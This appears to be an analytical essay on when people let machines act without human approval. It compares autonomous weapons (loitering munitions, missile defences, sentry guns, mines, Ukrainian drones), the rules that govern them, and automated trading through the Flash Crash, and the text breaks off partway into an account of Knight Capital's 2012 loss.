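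Even so, signal clarity does not explain which of the three American weapons entered service. The military deployed the one that attacked ships, but neither Tacit Rainbow, which hunted radars, nor LOCAAS, which hunted tanks. The hypothesis could still hold if Tacit Rainbow failed for reasons unrelated to its autonomy, such as cost. But by the same reasoning, the cancellation of LOCAAS is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because cost and technical trouble contributed to it too.

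Brimstone is the clearest counterexample. British crews assign it an area, and it searches there for armoured vehicles by comparing high-resolution radar images with a target signature. It can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. An operator can guide it with a laser, but otherwise it operates fully autonomously after launch. So by 2017 Britain had an operational missile that could pick out silent vehicles by itself.

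People limit the risk by restricting the area, which is the solution Bob Work described. Before launch, Brimstone's operator has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians might be in the area and program the missile accordingly.

Unease about autonomous weapons may also depend more on who could die than on how clear the signal is. Armada International writes that the autonomy of loitering weapons "didn't matter much" while they mainly attacked air-defence radars, and that moral concern grew as armies used them against people. Letting a machine decide to kill a soldier would probably remain controversial even if he carried a beacon that identified him perfectly.

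### What changed after 2017

Taiwan has also developed a weapon of this kind, the Chien Hsiang. Analysts cited by Watts and Bode call it a near-copy of Israel's Harpy, though Taiwanese officials say the resemblance is a coincidence. Taiwan planned to have 104 of them by 2025. If the weapon loses a radar's signal, it can reportedly circle for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on. Analysts think it could attack without a human in the loop.

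A more important change is that autonomous attack no longer requires a radar signal. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and an AI-enabled optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. These launches were not necessarily unsupervised attacks, since operators might still approve each target and use the software only to follow it during the final dive. But an army at war now has huge numbers of weapons whose makers have mostly solved the problem of recognising targets that emit no signal, so an inability to recognise such targets can no longer be the reason if operators still approve every attack.

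Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself in September 2026, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. If the map limited the search, the arrangement resembles Brimstone's, in which a person chooses the area and the machine chooses the target.

The United States never deployed Tacit Rainbow, but it is seeking a weapon to do much the same job. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the US Army wants a precision weapon that can strike air defences more than 100 kilometres away, and that it expected to award a prototype contract worth $100 million to $200 million in October 2026. The American company Palladyne planned to offer the Army adapted versions of IAI's weapons with added software for swarming.

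It is less clear that the Army wants to give up the choice of target. In May 2026 its soldiers fired five weapons from this programme during an exercise in Morocco. Ames (2026), in an article for the US Army, presents the trial as a demonstration of both autonomy and control over several weapons at once. An operator controlling several weapons would have less time to examine each target, but would still have more influence than the crew of an original Harpy.

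IAI has also put human control back into its own designs, even though the radar signal is as clear as it was for the first Harpy. The company showed the Mini Harpy in Washington in October 2025 with man-in-the-loop control, according to Army Recognition's *IAI’s Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025). Watts and Bode explain that when the radar seeker detects a signal, the weapon can turn its camera towards the source so that an operator can look at the target and approve the attack.

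This suggests that the Harpy's first operators may have let it choose targets because they had no practical way to review its choices at such a distance, and that later operators took back the decision once video links made review easy. The trend isn't uniform, since IAI still sells full autonomy as an option. But if clear signals were the main reason for delegating the choice, better communications should have had little effect on who chooses the target in attacks on radars.

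### Whose radar is it?

A radar's signature gives its type but not its owner. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to a US Central Command account reported by Fox News. The missile damaged the radar, but no Americans were hurt. Pilots had good reason to fear a Patriot's radar, because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the previous day and killed its two crew members, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* recounts.

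The Air Force insisted the pilot had not known the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Another F-16 pilot, less apologetic, said the batteries had been regularly locking on to American jets and that there was now one fewer radar to do so.

The pilot chose this target, so the incident was not a failure of authority delegated to the missile. It is also a poor example of an ambiguous signature, because Iraq had no Patriots, and anyone who correctly identified the radar's type would have known it was on the coalition's side. If the Air Force's account is right, the pilot had not made that identification. A weapon with an accurate target library that left out Patriots might not have attacked the radar.

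A library can't solve the problem when both sides own the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with Soviet-era S-300 air-defence systems. A weapon that attacks every S-300 radar might destroy one of its own side's, but programming it to ignore them all would spare the enemy's. Similarly, warships often carry the same commercial navigation radars as merchant ships. In both cases, the people launching the weapon have to know who is in the area.

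The signal also has to last until the weapon arrives. In April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a stray HARM hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria, but hurt nobody. A fast missile that loses the radar's signal will come down somewhere within minutes, while a loitering weapon can resume its search. If the Harpy NG can't find its assigned target, its operators can have it attack a second one or crash in an area they chose before launch.

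## Missile defences, sentry guns and battlefield drones

The Harpy is unusual among weapons that can attack without approval, because it goes looking for its targets. Most of the others wait for something to fly at them. In their 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 154 military systems that automate at least part of the work of targeting:

| What the system could do | Number of systems |
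|---|---|
| Advise an operator, who decides whether to fire | 50 |
| Attack without an operator's approval | 49 |
| Advise an operator, and possibly also attack alone | 31 |
| Find targets for others (all but perhaps one unarmed) | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, ground installations and vehicles from incoming projectiles. Crews generally supervise them and use the autonomous mode only when an attack would be over before a person could respond. The survey counted weapon models, so it shows what these systems could do but not how often crews let them fire autonomously.

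### Recognising a missile by how it flies

A missile defence can identify a missile by how it moves rather than what it looks like. Its radar repeatedly measures an object's position, and a computer works out the object's speed and path. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a warship's last line of defence, selects targets by checking whether an object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on course, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust.

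For an object flying in a straight line, the second test comes down to

miss distance = distance to the ship × sine of the angle between the object's course and the line to the ship

An object 5 kilometres away and 1 degree off a direct course will pass about 87 metres from the centre of the ship, which is close enough to count as a threat. If it is 10 degrees off, it will pass almost 870 metres away. At 300 metres a second, it will arrive in about 17 seconds.

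These measurements nearly settle whether the object is a legitimate target, because a ship may defend itself against anything about to hit it at the speed of a missile, no matter who fired it. The main danger is mistaking an aircraft that happens to fly like a missile for a real one. Radar pulses and human outlines are less conclusive because they don't reveal who owns the radar or what the person intends.

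To reduce that danger, operators give the system the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and define zones in which it can fire safely. Many longer-range defences also send a coded radio query, known as "identification, friend or foe". A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply could be hostile, civilian, or friendly with broken equipment. Close-in guns like the Phalanx seldom have this safeguard.

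The Centurion, the land version of the Phalanx, can engage only incoming projectiles, while the Phalanx at sea can also defend against fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is because hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders is more likely on land. This supports the weak version of the hypothesis, since the weapons are much the same and the designers allowed fewer kinds of target where the background was more cluttered. The evidence would be stronger if misidentification were the only extra risk on land, but a correctly aimed burst can also hurt people nearby.

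### Less than a second

Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles. A sensor detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer uses its speed and path to assess the threat, and the vehicle fires a countermeasure to destroy or deflect it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models, the oldest from 1978. All of them complete this sequence without human involvement, because there is no time for a person to approve or even supervise the shot.

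A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away, according to a report that the survey cites. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so a system that waited for human approval would react too late at close range.

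Missile and vehicle defences are the largest group of weapons that fits the hypothesis, but they are poor evidence for it. Their targets have clear signals and leave almost no time to decide, and either fact could explain why armies let these weapons fire autonomously.

Larger air defences help to separate the two explanations, because they have one mode in which an operator approves each launch and another in which the operator can only stop it. For the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, the mode depends on the circumstances and on the nature and imminence of the threat. The US Navy's Aegis combat system can also attack, but crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship missiles. If a crew approves each shot at a distant missile but not at a close one, lack of time is the likelier reason, since the radar and software haven't changed. But a missile's path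 also becomes easier to predict as it gets nearer, which could also explain the difference.

The United States pioneered vehicle defences but had not fielded any by 2017, even though the target signal is clear and the time to respond is short. Its military worried about the extremely short reaction times, enemy countermeasures, and the explosive rounds that many systems fire, which could kill civilians or friendly soldiers near the vehicle. Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties when it was used in Gaza in 2014.

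Trophy's designers seem to have wanted a person to be able to switch it off, even though nobody could intervene in a particular shot. A vehicle's crew can shut the system down. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if it loses contact with its remote operator, although an incoming rocket would be just as fast and just as easy to recognise.

### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

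During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radar missile. The criteria for such missiles were broad because they had to cover many types, and the Tornado's speed and descent fitted them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its equipment had failed.

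The soldiers fired because they believed a missile was coming straight at them. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if they had waited. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

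A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put much of the blame on a mismatch between the Patriot's design and the war in which it was used. Its operating procedures were largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

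The shoot-downs show how much the base rate matters. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. But two of the 11 objects that Patriots shot at in these cases were friendly, so precision was only about 82 percent. In a war with 900 missiles and the same two mistakes, precision would have been 99.8 percent.

It is less clear that more human control would have helped. A person fired at the Tornado after accepting the computer's classification. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, who were under stress and expected an attack, believed a combat aircraft was descending towards them.

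### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a turret that watches a border or a base and can detect people by their heat and movement. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, all completed between 2006 and 2010. Two of them, South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, reportedly alert an operator, who takes over and can warn the person through a loudspeaker before deciding whether to shoot.

The third is the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM. It can detect a human-sized target 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. DODAAM originally designed it to do everything alone, including questioning and warning whoever approached. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and another in which an operator supervises.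 It kept the fully autonomous mode, but said all its customers had chosen the one that required human approval.

The buyers wanted someone to check the gun's targets because it could find a person easily but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. This is good evidence that the risk of misidentification matters to buyers, since they gave it as their reason. However, the evidence comes from a manufacturer with a reason to reassure the public.

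Buyers may also have kept an operator for other reasons. Review is easy at a fixed post, where the operator can have a reliable connection and plenty of time, since someone walking 3 kilometres towards the gun would take more than half an hour. The stakes are also higher, because a wrong shot kills a person, while a wrong shot at a rocket usually wastes ammunition. Unclear signals, easy review and high stakes all favour keeping an operator, so we can't tell from sentry guns which of them matters most.

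An army could make the signal clearer by choosing where to put the gun. Some lawyers argue that full autonomy could be lawful where nobody expects civilians, as in the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea. A human shape there would be strong evidence of an enemy soldier, although it could also be a defector's. The argument remains untested in the zone because the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons there. Others think a fully autonomous sentry gun would be unlawful anywhere, because it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge whether an attack is proportionate.

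### Landmines

The landmine is the hardest case for the hypothesis. In 1862, more than a century before the Harpy, Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War buried shells that exploded when someone stepped on them. The trigger detects weight reliably, but it does not distinguish enemy soldiers from anyone else, or wartime from peacetime.

A mine is a case of delegated authority because nobody approves the explosion. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a mine doesn't select anything, since its victims come to it. But a sentry gun also waits for people to approach, and its buyers still insisted on an operator.

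The work of review helps explain why armies accepted such a crude weapon. Checking every footstep would require a guard at each minefield, and armies lay mines largely to avoid posting guards. The harm from mistaken detonations should still count heavily against mines, but much of it falls on civilians, often long after the army has left. An institution that counts only its own losses can therefore let a weapon kill on a very poor signal. Comparing the work of review with the expected harm predicts what an institution will do only if the harm is measured by what that institution cares about.

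Many governments later withdrew the permission. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode because of a person's presence or contact. It allows a soldier to set off a mine by remote control, so its members objected at least partly to the absence of a human decision. It also doesn't ban mines that need a vehicle's weight to explode. That weight is a slightly better signature because people on foot don't set off the mine, but it can't distinguish a tank from a bus. The exception fits the weak version, but governments may have made it because they wanted to keep weapons that stop tanks. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

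Mines disprove the claim that machines first killed without human approval where the target signal was clear. The hypothesis can hold only for weapons that are designed to identify their targets and that a person could realistically supervise.

### Drones that lose their pilots

The war in Ukraine has given armies a different reason to automate, which is that pilots can lose the radio link to their drones. A first-person-view drone carries a camera and explosives, and its pilot steers it into the target by watching the video. Both sides jam the link, and it is often weakest in the last seconds, when the drone is flying low and hills or buildings block the signal.

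Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without its pilot. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the video still works. Software on the drone then tracks that object from frame to frame and steers towards it, so the attack can continue if the link fails. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, reports that such software could recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres earlier.

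CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These figures don't imply great precision, because Ukrainian forces accepted a hit within a "reasonable radius". Some of the people CSIS interviewed make the drones, but even a much smaller gain would be a strong reason to stop relying on the pilot's link.

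This gives the drone control over the end of its flight but not over the choice of target. Without a link, however, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), citing an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment, reported that by August 2026 Ukraine was increasingly using drones that could finish an attack after jamming had cut off the operator. Trophy's designers made the weapon shut down when it lost a connection, but an enemy could easily defeat a drone that did the same by jamming it.

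CSIS found that full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield around the end of 2024, and that people still made the decision to attack. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. CSIS attributes the lack of full autonomy mainly to immature technology. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software had trouble following camouflaged or fast-moving targets. This supports the simple explanation that armies hadn't yet delegated the choice of target because the machines weren't good enough.

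The same study suggests that the machines' limits were changing quickly. It reports that inflatable tanks and camouflage confuse recognition software, but that good software can detect decoys that fool a person. Both can be true because developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its tricks.

### An interceptor and an unconfirmed test

Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system, tested in combat in the Kharkiv region, that automates 95 percent of an interception, from launch to destruction. An operator watches the targets, selects one and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, identifies it, tracks it and destroys it.

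The other 5 percent includes the decision to attack. A Shahed against an open sky should be easier to identify than a vehicle in a wood, and it has no crew. If clear signals were the main reason for delegation, this would be one of the first decisions Ukraine handed over. But a propeller-driven Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so the operator may have several minutes to decide. Requiring approval therefore has little downside, and it helps prevent Ukrainian drones from being shot down by mistake.

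The only report of Ukrainian drones killing people entirely on their own involves ground targets. In June 2026 a drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, said Ukrainian forces had tested a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked Russian soldiers without a human decision.

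Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and the account depends on Kokhanovskyy. He told *New Scientist* that people later found destroyed equipment and dead soldiers in the area where the drones had operated, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026). This would show that the drones hit something, but not how they chose it or what they would have done if a civilian had been there. Сизов adds that the technology is not widely used.

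Official policy would not allow such an attack. Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. The second rule is hard to reconcile with an interceptor advertised by the defence ministry, which identifies and attacks a Shahed by itself once an operator has chosen the target, so the rule either has exceptions or is narrower than it sounds.

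On 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia let AI choose the drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreck.

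Ukraine has an obvious interest in accusing Russia, and the recognition software could have been following a target that a person had picked. If the investigators are right, the drone may have identified the petrol station correctly and still killed three people it wasn't aiming at. In that case, a clearer target would not have saved them, because the fatal error was in how the drone flew.

### The sky or the ground?

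Among weapons that recognise their targets, air defences became autonomous first. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace automatic air defence to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, although it may have automated only tracking and aiming. Vehicle defences that automated the whole attack date from 1978. Weapons that could pick out silent vehicles came decades later, and reports of drones attacking people autonomously are more recent still. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020.

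This order is what the hypothesis predicts, but it also follows the progress of technology. A computer could predict an object's path long before it could recognise a camouflaged lorry. The more informative comparison is between weapons in use in recent years, by the time available as well as by the clarity of the signal:

| Weapon | Target | Does a match usually mean a legitimate target? | Time to decide | Who approves each attack? |
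|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defences | Rockets and missiles | Yes | Under a second | Nobody |
| Phalanx | Missiles | Yes | Seconds | Usually nobody |
| Ukrainian interceptor | Shahed drones | Yes | Minutes | An operator |
| Super aEgis II | People | No | Minutes | An operator |
| Anti-personnel mine | Whoever steps on it | No | None, as nobody is watching | Nobody |

The opportunity for review correctly predicts all five rows, while the clarity of the target signal makes the wrong prediction for the interceptor and the mine. Five weapons are far too few to settle the matter, and a different selection might fit the hypothesis better. Brimstone would fit both explanations less well if its crew had time to approve each target but let the missile choose anyway.

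Kokhanovskyy's test would fit the same pattern. Its drones were searching for soldiers and vehicles, which are much harder to identify than a Shahed, but they were flying where Russia could jam them. The interceptors' operators, defending Ukrainian territory, could usually expect a working link. If the test happened, Ukraine automated the harder identification task first, at least as an experiment.

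### Rules in Washington and Geneva

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, sets out American policy on these weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the new version added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

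The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons systems does not ban any particular weapon, but senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the military develops and deploys it, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. One exemption covers weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may select only equipment, not people, as targets.

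None of these conditions concerns how clear the target signal is. A Phalanx would qualify for the exemption, but a Harpy would not, and neither would a sentry gun that selected people as targets, even in a zone with no civilians. The exemption depends on urgency, defence, supervision and whether the target is a person or equipment. Officials may also have assumed that an incoming missile is easy to recognise. Signal clarity can still affect the tests that every weapon must pass.

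These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid revision could pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the changes shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgment.

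The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026). Suppliers may be an obstacle. Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

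There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, met in Geneva but could not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). More than 100 countries had wanted new law, but the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

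Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising the *Guardian*'s reporting, blames Russian objections during an all-night session. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names the United States. The members settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. For now, each army can largely decide, within the general laws of war, which targets a machine may choose.

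## Trading, card payments and money-laundering alerts

An order to buy shares reaches an exchange's computer as a short electronic message with separate fields for the stock, the side (buy or sell), the quantity, the price and the time. The computer doesn't have to pick the order out of clutter, as a weapon must to find its target. If clear signals bring autonomy, trading should have been one of the first activities that people handed over to machines.

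### One order, from decision to trade

Suppose someone at a pension fund decides to buy 100,000 shares of a company, trading at about $50 each, and chooses a program to carry out the purchase. A single order for 100,000 shares would push up the price, so the program splits it into many small ones. Traders call the large order the parent and the small ones its children.

1. The program reads the latest prices and volumes and decides to buy 300 shares now, at no more than $50.02 each.
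2. The broker's software checks this child order against limits on price, size and the fund's credit.
3. A router, another piece of software, picks an exchange and sends the order there.
4. The exchange's computer compares it with the sell orders already waiting. It takes the lowest price first and, where prices are equal, the order that arrived first. If 200 shares are on offer at $50.01 and 500 at $50.02, the fund buys the 200 and then 100 of the 500, for $15,004 in all.
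5. The exchange reports the trade. The program subtracts 300 from the number of shares it still has to buy, and starts again.

The exchange's part is mechanical and has one right answer, but the program's part is closer to a forecast because no data field contains the price a minute from now.

The difference matters most for high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second for the firm's own profit. Suppose such a program gains one cent a share on 51 percent of its trades and loses one cent a share on the rest. It earns an average of 2 cents on a 100-share trade, or $2,000 a day if it trades 10 million shares. Nobody would pay a person to approve each 100-share trade, since the most it can lose is a dollar.

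Trading fits the hypothesis well if the target is an order, which the machine can read perfectly. The signal for whether a trade will be profitable is very poor, but firms still let machines trade on their own because each mistake costs little.

### The specialist's button

Stock exchanges stopped requiring human approval of orders at very different times, although the orders contained the same fields. The Pacific Coast Stock Exchange introduced an electronic system called SCOREX in the late 1960s for odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, a history of the American stock markets, credits Bill Lupien, an exchange official, with the first electronic trade. NASDAQ introduced electronic execution in 1984, according to the SEC Historical Society.

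The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated the handling of orders but left the decision to trade with people. From 1976 a computer system carried small orders to the specialist, the floor trader who ran the market in a particular stock. Its successor, SuperDOT, arrived in 1984 and by 1999 was handling 90 percent of the exchange's volume. But specialists "still had to basically press the button", the economist Larry Harris told the SEC Historical Society.

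The exchange could have removed the button much sooner. In 1978 it agreed to an electronic link with its regional rivals, but a teletype machine printed each incoming order on paper and a specialist executed it. Lupien, who had proposed the link, recalled that automatic execution was possible but that the NYSE didn't want it. Its chairman argued in 1980 that its technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". The floor brokers, floor traders and specialists who earned their living from that judgment also owned the exchange.

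Someone with a very large order may want a specialist's help finding a buyer without alarming the market, while an odd lot hardly moves the price. That could explain why the Pacific Coast exchange automated the smallest orders first, but not why New York kept a person in charge of small orders for almost four decades longer.

The NYSE took back some of the authority it had given to machines. By the 1980s, firms were using SuperDOT for program trading, in which a computer sends orders for a whole basket of stocks at once. One form, index arbitrage, profits from gaps between the prices of stocks and of futures on them. WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reported that after the crash of October 1987, the exchange asked its members to stop using SuperDOT for index arbitrage until further notice. The orders were as easy to read as before the crash, but the exchange had become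 more afraid of their combined effect.

Regulation and competition finally removed the button. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had long protected prices quoted on the NYSE floor. Other markets were not supposed to trade at a worse price, even if the floor took many seconds to respond. In 2005 the SEC ended this protection for manual quotes, and in October 2006 the NYSE began offering fully automated access to its own. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) compares trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after:

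| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of the volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Time to execute a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

By 2010, most estimates put high-frequency trading at half or more of American share volume. In Europe it was between 24 and 43 percent, according to WatersTechnology. These figures are rough because, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes, the term has no precise legal definition.

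Bringing the button back would now be impossible. American investors traded an average of 17.6 billion shares a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). If the average trade were still 268 shares, that would be about 2,800 trades a second while the market is open.

Clear signals may have been necessary for automation, but they can't explain the gap of almost 40 years between the Pacific Coast and New York exchanges. Exchange ownership and customers' ability to take their orders elsewhere explain it much better.

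### Dairy futures and euros

Futures markets allow a similar comparison between products. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used transaction records from CME, the large Chicago exchange, to measure the share of trading volume that came from automated systems. They work for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator.

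| Product | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Dairy (part of agriculture) | 14.6% | 22.9% |

Electronic orders for milk and euro futures have the same kind of fields, and a computer reads both without error. Yet automated systems accounted for most of the trading in euros and less than a quarter of the trading in milk. Metals trading also became far more automated within two years, though the orders had not become any clearer.

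The simpler explanation is that a firm that wrote a program to trade dairy contracts would have had few trades from which to recover the cost, since those contracts' share of CME's volume rounds to zero. One could instead argue that the relevant signal is the information behind the order, and that currency markets are easier to follow by machine than the health of dairy herds.

The share of volume traded by machines also varied with the kind of trade. For futures on the S&P 500 share index, it was 77 percent in simple trades but only 32 percent in spreads, which combine two or more contracts. Haynes and Roberts found that spread prices move much less, so speed is probably less useful in trading them.

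### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes that were already down 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the two regulators' official report.

According to the report, a large mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company could have entered the orders by hand, but it used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more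 than five hours.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders are probably among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The price falls about 3 percent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
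| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes, having sold into the recovery as well. |

The algorithm's input was exact, since the exchange counts every contract traded. But the algorithm used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, and volume was a poor indicator of that on the day. When traders pass the same contracts around among themselves, volume rises without any new buyers.

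An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume can drive up its own selling. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm sells 9 percent of all volume, including its own sales. It will settle at 989 contracts a minute. If traders resell each of its contracts five times, every sale adds six contracts to the volume, and the algorithm settles at about 1,960, roughly double, although no one new wants to buy. If they resold each contract more than about ten times, its selling would keep growing without limit.

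The trouble then spread to individual stocks. Many trading firms had software that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could work out what was going on. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed much of the market's demand. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only a few stocks.

As a result, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them after the market closed.

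No machine misread an order during the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, said that its markets "functioned properly" and its safeguards worked as designed. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. If so, most of the programs did what their owners expected, and the harm came from how they affected one another. This is a problem for the premise that misidentification is the main risk of letting a machine act without review.

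### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it had failed to update one computer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight's router divided parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

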